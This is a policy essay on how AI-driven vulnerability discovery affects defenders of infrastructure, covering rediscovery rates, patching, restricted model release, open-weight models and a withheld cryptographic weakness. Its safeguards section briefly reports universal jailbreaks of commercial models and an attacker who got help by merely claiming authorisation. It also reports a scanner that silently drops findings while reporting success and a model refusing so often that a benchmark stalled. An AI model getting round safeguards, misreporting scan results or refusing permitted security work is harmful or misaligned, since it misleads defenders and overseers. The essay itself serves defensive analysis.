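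A rough calculation with invented figures shows why a quiet period should reassure a utility less about states with hidden access than about criminals. Suppose a state with hidden access has only a 5% chance of causing a visible disaster within six months, because it is saving that access for a crisis, and that the chance is 1% if it has no access. Six quiet months then lower the odds that it has access by only about 4%. Now suppose that criminals able to shut down utilities would visibly do so within six months 80% of the time, and that the chance of a visible shutdown is 30% without such criminals. Six quiet months then lower the odds that they exist by about 71%. The difference between the two cases does not depend on the exact figures.

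## Do defenders and attackers find the same flaws, and do the flaws run out?

A head start helps defenders only if they remove flaws that attackers would later have found. Different AI models seem to find the same flaws more often than different human researchers did, but each model still misses many flaws that others find. Large, old programs show no sign of running out of flaws, although a few smaller, heavily checked ones may be close.

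Suppose Mythos Preview finds a flaw in a pump controller's software, and the utility installs a fix. A year later, a criminal gets a comparable model. The fix deprives the criminal of a way in only if that model would have found the same flaw.

### Rediscovery before AI

Rediscovery happens when independent parties find the same flaw. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other.

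Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, argued in 2004 that rediscovery might be too rare to justify the search for flaws. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. Reporting it leads to a fix, but also to attacks on people who haven't installed the fix, at a cost C_pub. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the flaw too, which has probability p. The attacker then exploits it secretly, at a cost C_priv, until somebody notices and the public attacks follow as well. Reporting therefore reduces the expected damage only if

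p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks do as much damage as public ones, p has to be above 50%. The data couldn't rule out that people kept finding flaws at a constant rate for years, as they would if there were so many flaws that repairs barely reduced the supply. Any one flaw would then be unlikely to turn up twice. Rescorla assumed that researchers examine different parts of a program and find its flaws more or less at random. A critic objected on a mailing list that experienced people think alike and so find the same bugs, but Rescorla (2004) replied that this did not follow.

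Later studies measured rediscovery directly. Andy Ozment found that Microsoft credited more than one finder for just under 8% of the flaws in its bulletins from 2002 to 2004. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris looked for duplicate reports among more than 2,600 flaws and found an overall rate of 12.7%, with rates for individual products ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. At the overall rate, secret attacks would have to do about seven times as much damage as public ones for reporting flaws to be worthwhile in Rescorla's calculation.

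These rates count only people who reported what they found. In 2017, the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private stockpile. It estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year, and that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average. Katie Moussouris, who has run programmes that pay for bug reports, used a model to estimate the overlap between attackers' and defenders' finds at 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature software, according to Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools*.

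Ozment and Stuart Schechter also tested whether the supply of flaws shrinks. They followed the OpenBSD operating system for seven and a half years and found that reports of its oldest flaws became rarer, contrary to Rescorla's worry. But the decline was slow, and half of those flaws lasted at least 2.6 years. Fewer reports can also mean that the people looking have reached the limit of their skill, since the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview later found was there for most of the study.

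### Duplicate reports in 2026

AI will probably make rediscovery more common, because thousands of people can use the same model to search the same popular project with similar instructions, and different companies' models learn from similar data.

Linux maintainers say different people are now reporting the same flaws. Willy Tarreau, quoted by Willison (2026), said reports to the Linux kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. He said duplicates, which had never happened before, now arrived daily. Greg KH (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk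 security reports* (2026). The kernel's rules now require people to report AI-found bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*.

Other projects also receive duplicate reports. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that the project received more than one report of "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs. Lang (2026), of the Linux company Red Hat, said duplicates support the view that defenders should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public. Garrity found 18 flaws on Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

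Part of this increase would have happened even if AI tools were no more likely than people to find the same flaws. The number of reports to the kernel list grew about twentyfold, so each report had about twenty times as many others it could match. Controlled tests avoid this problem.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten cheap models on 95 flaws that the startup AISLE's AI system had found in eight open-source projects. Each model received the files containing the flaws but was not told what was wrong. With four attempts at each flaw, the best model found 65. Together the models found 84, but only 21 of those were found by all ten. Each model's results also varied between attempts, and on average a single attempt found only 68% of the flaws the same model found in four.

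That test made rediscovery easier by pointing the models to the right files and using only flaws that an AI had already found. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) also supplied the files, but used six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found two of them, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, set a harder and more realistic task, giving seven models twelve components of the Windows kernel from December 2025 with no source code and no hints. The models found 70 distinct flaws that still worked on the September 2026 version, but only 16 of them were found by more than one model. In 77 of 110 cases, at least one other model had looked at the function containing the flaw without reporting one. This supports Rescorla's reply to the critic, since two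 searchers can examine the same code and find different things.

The 16 out of 70 figure probably understates the overlap, because Microsoft had already had nine months to remove the flaws that were easiest to find. The number of the models' finds that Microsoft had dealt with by then is more useful to a defender. The table below, calculated from Kim and colleagues' results, counts a flaw once for each model that found it.

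| What the flaw allows | Found in the December version | Blocked by September | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code remotely or gaining extra privileges | 64 | 54 | 84% |
| Reading protected memory | 114 | 64 | 56% |
| Only crashing the machine | 70 | 20 | 29% |
| All | 248 | 138 | 56% |

Microsoft had therefore blocked most of the finds that would be most useful to an attacker. In 48 of the 54 serious cases it had fixed the flaw itself, and in the other six an update interfered with the attack. But Microsoft has far more security staff than most makers of industrial equipment, and a computer still running the December version has all of these flaws. The models also found only 58 of the 228 known flaws that Microsoft's updates fixed in the same period, so many of those fixes made no difference against these particular models.

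### How much the overlap is worth

Suppose attackers with a new model could find 300 flaws in a region's infrastructure software, and defenders have already found 80% of them, or 240. Attackers can still use about 271 of the 300 if owners have installed fixes for 12% of those 240, and 84 if owners have installed fixes for 90%.

The number of flaws left for attackers is N × (1 − o × f), where N is the number they can find, o is the share of those that defenders have also found, and f is the share of the flaws found by both that have been fixed on running systems.

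| Share also found by defenders | Left if owners fix 12% | Left if owners fix 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 12.7% (the 2017 rediscovery rate) | 295 | 266 |
| 40% | 286 | 192 |
| 80% | 271 | 84 |
| 100% | 264 | 30 |

With an 80% overlap, the result depends mostly on the share of flaws fixed. Raising that share from 12% to 90% removes 187 more flaws, whereas finding every flaw but still fixing only 12% removes just seven more. But if the overlap is as low as it was in 2017, even very good patching leaves attackers with nearly all the flaws they could find, because the share removed can't exceed the smaller of the overlap and the share fixed.

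For open-source software, the share of flaws fixed is probably the smaller one. Anthropic knows of released fixes for about 12% of the flaws it has reported, and the share with fixes installed must be lower. But the formula assumes that owners fix flaws at random. If they fix the serious ones first, as Microsoft did, attackers lose more than the total suggests.

An attacker also needs only one usable flaw. If a system has five flaws that attackers could find, and defenders have a 72% chance (80% × 90%) of removing each one, the chance that they remove all five is only 19%, assuming the repairs are independent.

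### Does more searching favour defenders?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, predicted that increasing both sides' investment would help attackers at first and defenders later. In their model, a program has N flaws, and each side finds a random set of them. The attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D. As long as neither has found everything, the expected number that only the attacker knows about is

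A × (N − D) / N.

Suppose the program has 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard. If each finds 10, the two sets will overlap very little, so the attacker has about nine flaws that the defender doesn't know about. If each finds 50, the attacker has about 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to about nine, because the defender has found nearly everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe added that attackers and defenders using automated tools might find the same flaws more often than people searching by hand do, which would favour defenders from the start.

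The model assumes that a flaw stops being useful to attackers once the defender finds it. Suppose instead that defenders fix only a share f of what they find. If the attacker has found A of the N flaws and the defender has found D, the attacker has A × (1 − f × D/N) usable flaws. With equal effort on both sides, that number peaks when each side has found N/(2f) flaws, which they can reach only if f is above one half. If defenders fix 12%, more searching by both sides always gives attackers more usable flaws, and when both sides have found all 100 flaws, attackers can still use 88. The predicted gain for defenders therefore depends on fixing more than half of what they find.

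It also depends on whether defenders invest at all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that if only the attacker invests, the attacker gains. A small utility may have no one searching its equipment's software for flaws, however much is spent on defence overall.

Project Glasswing provides an early test. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the project's launch members and IBM, which joined in May, with Chinese technology companies that Anthropic bars from using its models. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to the Chinese companies, and took no longer to fix flaws reported to them. If they were finding flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, attackers should have had fewer zero-days to use against these companies' products.

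The predicted benefit had not appeared by autumn 2026. Both before and after the launch, these companies disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell only because the companies disclosed many more flaws that nobody was exploiting. Mosk's figures rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. The extra disclosures did not set off the wave of attacks that some people feared. Attackers had developed many of that period's zero-days before April, so any benefit may appear later.

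Mosk also found that outside researchers who had worked only on these companies' products reported 57% fewer flaws in them after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. Part of the fall may continue an earlier trend. If attackers respond in the same way, better-defended browsers and operating systems could push them towards software that few people check, such as the firmware in industrial equipment.

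Attackers exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws whose discovery was attributed to AI in the first half of 2026, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

### Do stronger models find fewer flaws?

If a program were running out of flaws, each new search should find fewer serious ones. In Firefox, Mythos Preview instead found over ten times as many flaws as a weaker model had. Schneier (2026) noted in February that AI had also found twelve new flaws in OpenSSL, despite two decades of expert audits.

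In curl, by contrast, Mythos Preview found little that earlier AI scans had missed. Curl is much smaller than a browser, so a thorough search may be able to find most of its flaws.

Kim and colleagues' experiment shows how easily a weak searcher can make a program seem nearly free of flaws. They gave each model three million output tokens per Windows component and counted the flaws it found in each million.

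| Model | First million | Second million | Third million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 51 | 22 | 43 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 |

With the same extra budget as Grok, GPT-6 Sol found 43 more flaws in the same code, though Grok's results alone had suggested that almost none were left. When the researchers ran GPT-6 Sol again with different tools for reading compiled code, the total number of unfixed flaws rose from 70 to 146. Of the 76 new flaws, 58 turned up in only one run.

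Only 21 of the 146 flaws were serious enough to let an attacker run code remotely or gain extra privileges, and more than half would only crash the machine. A large program can therefore become much harder to take over while researchers keep finding hundreds of minor bugs in it.

The search method matters as well as the model. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes a tool that first works out what each part of a program is supposed to do and then looks for violations. The tool found more than twice as many new bugs as either of two rival tools in the same software. With an open-weight DeepSeek model, it found more flaws on average than the rivals did with Claude.

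Some scanners also discard real findings without telling the user. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes how deepsec, a tool from the software company Vercel, compares each new finding with old ones by type and title. If a programmer brings back a flaw that was marked as fixed, the tool treats the finding as a duplicate, leaves it out of the report and ends the scan as a success. A supplier's clean scan therefore doesn't prove to a utility that a product is safe.

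### New flaws and old versions

Programmers keep adding flaws while others remove them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models the hidden flaws in a system as a pool that new code refills. If nobody adds code, the search eventually empties the pool. If programmers keep adding code, faster searching produces a burst of findings, and then the rate of findings settles to the rate at which programmers create new flaws.

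Suppose a company's programmers add 100 flaws a year. Searching ten times as efficiently would eventually cut the number hidden at any moment to a tenth. The company would still have to fix 100 a year, but attackers would have fewer to find and less time to find them. The company could also do much of the finding and fixing before releasing a product, when a fix doesn't depend on customers installing it.

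AI tools now write much of the new code, and they make mistakes too. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) compared code from three models and found 17 kinds of vulnerability, nine of which appeared in the code of all three. None of the models wrote noticeably safer code than the others. If AI lets companies write more code without making each line safer, new flaws will appear faster. Mistakes that several models share are also easier to look for, which helps whichever of the attackers or defenders looks first.

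Old versions of software have the opposite problem, because their existing flaws often go unfixed. Chainguard, which sells secured open-source software, has collected more than 40,000 AI findings from over 500 projects. In *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (The Hacker News, 2026), the company writes that many of them affect only old versions that people still use. The maintainers fixed the current version, sometimes years ago, without issuing a warning, and they usually won't repair the old one. Firmware from 2015 gains no new flaws, but a pump controller running it keeps the existing ones until its owner installs an update.

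### Removing whole classes of flaw

Developers can also prevent some kinds of flaw altogether. C and C++ let a program write data, such as a long name, past the end of the space set aside for it. This memory error can give an attacker control of the machine. Memory-safe languages such as Rust check for such errors before the program runs, or stop the program when one occurs. Microsoft and Google have each said that memory errors caused about 70% of the serious flaws in major products written in C and C++.

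Developers can benefit from memory-safe languages without rewriting all their old code. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% in about five years, mainly because its programmers wrote new code in memory-safe languages. They left most of the old code alone, and its flaws became rarer as people found and fixed them. Mythos Preview's discovery of flaws in decades-old code makes leaving old code alone look riskier. In remarks quoted by the security blog Defendermate, Alex Stamos suggested that perhaps nothing written in memory-unsafe languages will be secure against superintelligent bug-finders.

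Memory-safe programs still have flaws in how they check logins, permissions and input, and cheap models are good at finding these. More than half of the flaws in HoF-Bench were in programs written in the memory-safe languages PHP or JavaScript. One of those programs was OpenEMR, which clinics use for medical records. The typical model found 81% of the JavaScript flaws and 63% of the PHP flaws, but only 31% of the C flaws. A hospital that replaced an old C program with a new web application could avoid memory errors and still be an easier target for an attacker with a cheap model.

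## What could give defenders more time?

Defenders gain time when attackers get good models later or when fixes reach running systems sooner. Delaying attackers has given defenders months at most, and GLM-5.3 and other open-weight models have already closed much of that gap for the skills Mythos Preview had in April. Faster repair helps for longer, because a fixed flaw stays fixed whichever model attackers get next. But there are too few people who can check, test and install the fixes.

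### Giving defenders the model first

With a restricted release, the developer picks the customers, watches how they use the model and can cut off their access. Anthropic said in June that new members of Project Glasswing had to meet security requirements before they could use Mythos Preview. Otherwise, an attacker could have used the model by breaking into a careless member's network.

The early members got a head start of several months, and the model helped them with more than finding flaws. Anthropic reports that the model helped one member bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account.

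Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but give only trusted testers its strongest hacking abilities at first. The company planned this limit because Astra had reached what OpenAI calls a "critical" level of hacking skill.

The main complaint about restricted release is that it leaves out small utilities and most countries. Anthropic said in June that it planned to expand Glasswing to more countries. An excluded utility still benefits when a Glasswing member repairs a product the utility uses, but it can't use the model to search its own network for intruders or to check local software that no member maintains.

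Verifying users is a way to give more people access. Through its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic lets security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. A verification programme can require proof that the work is authorised, whereas the hacker in Addis Ababa only had to say that it was.

A spy could still set up a convincing security company or steal an approved user's login. The checks may also exclude legitimate defenders, such as a plant engineer who is responsible for security at a small waterworks but spends an hour a week on it and has no security qualifications.

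### Safeguards on public models

Developers train closed models to refuse harmful requests, and many also use separate programs to screen requests and answers. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often.

Other closed models were easier to misuse. According to the same article, another nonprofit, Far.ai, tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 and discovered universal jailbreaks by the hundred. A universal jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards on many subjects. The developer of a closed model can at least block a jailbreak after learning about it.

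Strict safeguards also hinder defenders. To confirm that a patch works, a programmer may need to attack the old version and then try the same attack on the new one. In June Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release of a model with Mythos-level skills, and that it knew of no other developer that did.

Uren thinks that forcing developers to add "extreme guardrails" would achieve little, because much ordinary hacking no longer needs the best models. That is a good reason not to rely on safeguards, but they still have some value because a criminal blocked from using a closed model has to use an open one, which is usually several months behind.

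### The US government steps in

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licence requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

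The directive suspended all access to the two models, so defenders also lost them for 19 days. Attackers who used open-weight models were unaffected. A utility or supplier that relies on one closed model therefore needs an alternative, especially if it is outside the United States and has little influence over American policy.

By November Anthropic had released two versions of the same model, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for verified access to Mythos 5.2.

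It is hard to say how much time the government's early access has given defenders. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Thirty days' warning could be enough for a power company to patch its firewalls and remote-access servers, but it is too short to patch most controllers.

### Protecting weights and restricting chips

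All these restrictions fail if somebody steals the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND Corporation report, lists 38 ways to do so and concludes that protecting against the most capable states would take years of further work.

AI developers can make a model harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights, as Anthropic began doing in 2025. If the limit were one megabyte a second, a thief would need about eight days to copy a 700-gigabyte model, and security staff would have that long to notice. Such limits also hinder the developer's own engineers and can't stop another company from training a comparable model and publishing it.

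American controls on chip exports make it harder for Chinese companies to train new models, although developers can make up for some of the missing computing power with distillation. The controls also reduce American chipmakers' sales and encourage China to develop its own chips. They do much less to stop people from using existing models, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A criminal can run GLM-5.3 on a rented server.

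### Should governments limit open-weight models?

A government could require a security review before a developer publishes a model's weights, as China is considering for advanced models. The Next Web reported that the American framework did not cover open models at the time. Developers can also delay a release voluntarily, but the delay may be short. Z.ai decided to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks.

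Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks developers should not publish dangerous capabilities. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, says these models are valuable for defence. His company used one of them, GLM-5.2, to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI, and he says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

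Papadatos is right about hospitals, which often have to wait for a manufacturer's fix even when they know what is wrong. But limits on releasing open-weight models would also hurt defenders who can't get the best closed models, or who don't want to send details of a power grid to a foreign company. The limits would also have to cover every country with a capable developer, since attackers anywhere could use a model released in one country.

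Some companies are trying to make open models safer without restricting them. Mistral has published Shieldstral, a small model that checks text and images against rules written in ordinary language. It can protect a company's public chatbot, but a criminal can run an open model privately without it. Cisco's Antares models, which are also open, specialise in finding flaws in code, so they may be more useful to defenders who lack access to closed models.

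### How much is a delay worth?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner argues that the cost of matching a given model falls so quickly that governments could keep the capability scarce only with very intrusive controls, and that they should instead use the limited time the buffer gives them to prepare. On this view, a restricted release can succeed even if attackers get an equally good model a few months later.

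Uren argues that open models have made the debate over restricting Mythos pointless. He writes that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". Toner and Uren both expect this to happen, but Toner gives more weight to the months before it does.

Uren is mostly right about the skills models had in April 2026. But the best closed models keep improving, and each new skill gives defenders another buffer before open models catch up. Uren's evidence shows that open models don't catch up in everything at once. Kimi 2.5 came out one to two months after the closed models evaluators compared it with. It was competitive on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

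A delay is useful only if defenders can finish something before it ends. Suppose a restriction delays attackers by three months. A plant that stops for maintenance every three months can install its updates once in that time, but a plant that stops once a year has only a one-in-four chance of stopping before the delay ends. At the pace on Anthropic's dashboard, three months would add about 295 open-source fixes, less than 7% of the November backlog. Restrictions would therefore improve safety much more if repairs were faster.

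### Fixes written by AI

AI models can find flaws and also write fixes. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the competing systems did both without human help. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in real open-source programs. The systems found 54 of them and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

Many of Glasswing's members now use Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before release, according to Anthropic. Models can also help rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages, which used to be too expensive for most companies.

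The main objection is that the patches are unreliable. About half of them failed in the research that Hoodlet co-authored, and radare2's developer found that many treated only the symptom. A patch can block the input used to demonstrate a flaw but leave other ways to trigger it, so repeating the original attack won't show that the patch is incomplete. A better check is to have a second model try to break the patched program, then run the program's ordinary tests and have someone who knows the code read the change. For a pump controller, staff also have to test the real equipment.

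Writing patches faster may not change when a utility installs them. In the earlier example, the pump's manufacturer took 90 days to build new firmware. If AI cut that to 10 days, the fix would be ready in April 2026, but a utility whose plant stops every March would still install it in March 2027. A plant that stops every three months could install it in June instead of September. Plant owners and manufacturers therefore need to plan together, since faster work on a fix helps only if the fix is ready for an earlier stop.

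### Paying for maintainers' time

Most of the help Anthropic has promised defenders is credits for using its models. Credits pay for searching for vulnerabilities and drafting fixes, but maintainers are mainly short of time. If an experienced engineer costs $200,000 a year, the $4 million Anthropic promised in donations would pay for 20 engineers for one year, shared among thousands of projects.

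Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project that will help maintainers sort and process reports. In June OpenAI announced Patch the Planet, a programme with the security company Trail of Bits to improve the security of open-source software. This kind of help probably does more for an overloaded project than another list of possible flaws. Radare2's rapid repairs show how much paid time can help.

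Even with funding, it takes time to find or train people who understand an old program, and maintainers have reason to be careful about whom they trust. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression tool used throughout Linux. Someone had spent about two years helping its overworked maintainer, gained the right to publish new versions and then added the backdoor. Security organisations that pay engineers can reduce this danger by vouching for them, but maintainers still need time to review their work.

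### Help for small operators

The Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies told executives in June 2026 that "the timeline is not years, it is months," in a statement quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. They asked boards to make sure their defences would work in a real incident, to reconsider old compromises between security and other goals, and to use AI for defence as well as efficiency.

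More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, gave a similar warning in an open letter in August. They said organisations had "a limited window" and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

A large power company can assign staff and money to respond to such a warning, but a town waterworks with two operators needs somebody else to do much of the work. Anthropic offers qualifying security teams the tools it developed with Glasswing's members, including one that maps a program, runs several searches at once and sorts the results. These tools suit a controller's manufacturer, but a small waterworks has neither a security team nor the source code.

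Shared services could give defenders more time. CISA offers utilities free scans of their internet-facing systems and says that organisations typically reduce their exposure by 40% in the first year. One scanning team can serve thousands of utilities. Somebody still has to fix the problems a scan finds, but many of them, such as a controller that anyone can reach over the internet, don't require new firmware.

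Volunteers and contractors can do some of that work. DEF CON Franklin, a programme that grew out of a hacker conference, began by sending volunteers to a handful of water utilities in four states. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so volunteers can reach only a small share. A regional team that maintained the inventory, backups and firewalls of fifty utilities could do more, though anyone who broke into its systems might reach all fifty.

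Shared services also depend on steady funding. For two decades, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center warned American state and local governments about attacks with federal support. CISA ended its funding agreement in September 2025, and the centre began charging for membership. Organisations with the smallest security budgets are the most likely to drop out when a service starts charging.

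### Keeping an encryption flaw secret

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI faced a case in which publication seemed especially dangerous. While testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and they have not published their methods or named the affected algorithms. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026).

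Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that experts believe an attacker can't solve in a useful amount of time. A large enough quantum computer could break the two most common systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. The American standards agency NIST has therefore approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that rely on different mathematics. The companies said the new weaknesses did not affect those standards.

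Anthropic's earlier *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world was still choosing its new algorithms. The December findings, however, concern cryptography that people already rely on.

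Withholding the attack method makes more sense here than for an ordinary software flaw, because switching to a post-quantum algorithm, unlike releasing a software patch, reveals nothing about how to attack the old version. Infrastructure owners can therefore move to the new standards without learning the method.

The warning itself still gave outsiders a possible clue to the secret. On 2 December the NSA told the owners of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the recommended algorithms that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had favoured the same alternatives. If Valsorda is right, the secret lost an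 important part of its protection within hours, because researchers elsewhere would know to study these curves.

### What separate discoveries imply

The joint statement does not say whether the two companies found the same weakness. If they did, two teams with leading models found it within a short time of each other, and a third could too. If they found different ones, there may be more to find. In either case, withholding the methods may not keep attackers from these weaknesses for long.

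A weakness becomes harder to keep secret as more developers catch up. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each laboratory with a good enough model independently has a 10% chance a month of finding a particular weakness. The chance that no other laboratory has found it after six months is 53% if one other is searching, but only 15% if three are. Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that some experts put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind American ones.

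Wheatley, citing Reuters, reports that the NSA asked the laboratories to pause their code-breaking research. Anthropic reportedly stopped in October, and Google and OpenAI in November. The agency was also considering requiring researchers to get security clearances and laboratories to show it any new code-breaking discovery first. The clearance requirement would probably force many of the laboratories' foreign employees to stop working on the subject.

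A pause makes sense only if it slows attackers more than defenders. It may reduce the chance of a leak, but it does not stop research in other countries, and it could let researchers there find the next weakness first. The independent security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for more testing in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), and the two companies cited Goldwasser in their statement.

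Secrecy also caused confusion. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, says people mixed up the secret findings with theoretical work on post-quantum algorithms that Anthropic had just published. According to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had been briefed, and he told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The Financial Times later reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a common form of RSA. Bitcoin, which uses elliptic curves, lost more than 20% of its value.

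In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) worries that frightened organisations will rush to replace their encryption and cause new failures. A hospital, for example, could cut its scanners off from its records. Soghoian also objects to letting intelligence agencies decide what to keep secret, since the NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics behind encryption.

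On balance, withholding the methods was reasonable, because publishing an attack would have exposed systems that their owners could not change for years. The case for withholding the names of the affected algorithms is weaker, because owners need the names to decide what to replace first, and a capable attacker may be able to guess them anyway.

### Why devices will be slow to change

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations that run critical systems to finish their most important migration work by 1 January 2031, Hurst reports. An attacker who found the weaknesses in 2027 could therefore have more than three years to use them against organisations that keep to the British timetable.

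Infrastructure uses cryptography for key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret key so that nobody else can read their messages, and for digital signatures, which prove where something came from. Many controllers check a signature before they accept new firmware. *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) describes findings by MITRE, an American research organisation, that products with post-quantum key exchange were already shipping but post-quantum signatures lagged behind.

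Signatures matter more for a pump controller, because an attacker who could forge the manufacturer's signature could get the controller to accept malicious firmware as genuine. If the part of the controller that checks signatures is in permanent memory, the owner has to replace the circuit board to update it. An old controller may also have little memory to spare for post-quantum signatures. A signature from ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standard, takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for one from a common 256-bit elliptic curve.

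Even a controller that can switch to a new signature system has to do so before attackers can forge signatures under the old one, because it uses the old system to check the update that installs the new one. After that point, attackers can send a false update first, and the controller can't distinguish it from a real one. The controller must also stop trusting the old system, because, as Hurst points out for web certificates, a device that trusts both remains exposed.

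Key exchange is easier to change, but changing it doesn't protect traffic that has already been sent. Spies who record a power company's encrypted traffic today can decrypt it later if they learn how to break the old method. Changing passwords and keys makes some of that traffic useless to them, but a map of the grid may stay useful for decades.

Many industrial devices, such as controllers that accept Modbus commands from anyone, have no encryption to break, so their owners gain more from a firewall than from a new encryption algorithm. But the remote-access server in front of a controller does rely on cryptography, and owners can usually update it years before they can update the controller.

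Starting with new equipment costs the least. Hurst suggests asking suppliers to show how they would change the algorithm that checks a device's firmware. If the change would require a new circuit board, the buyer can choose another product. A utility that buys a controller in 2026 without asking may keep it until the 2040s.

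## How can the window be estimated for a given system?

An owner can estimate how long a flaw leaves a system exposed by counting the days from when an attacker could first have a working exploit to when the fix is installed. In the examples below, the same attacker has 18 days to attack a browser and almost a year to attack a plant controller, even though both fixes are released on the same day.

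### The formula

Start counting on the day defenders first got the capability. For Mythos Preview, day 0 is 7 April 2026. Then estimate five numbers for one flaw, one system and one attacker:

- A is the day the attacker can find and exploit the flaw unaided.
- N is the day the attacker gets a model that can turn published fixes into exploits.
- P is the day the fix becomes public.
- b is the number of days the attacker needs to build an exploit from the fix.
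- D is the day the owner installs the fix.

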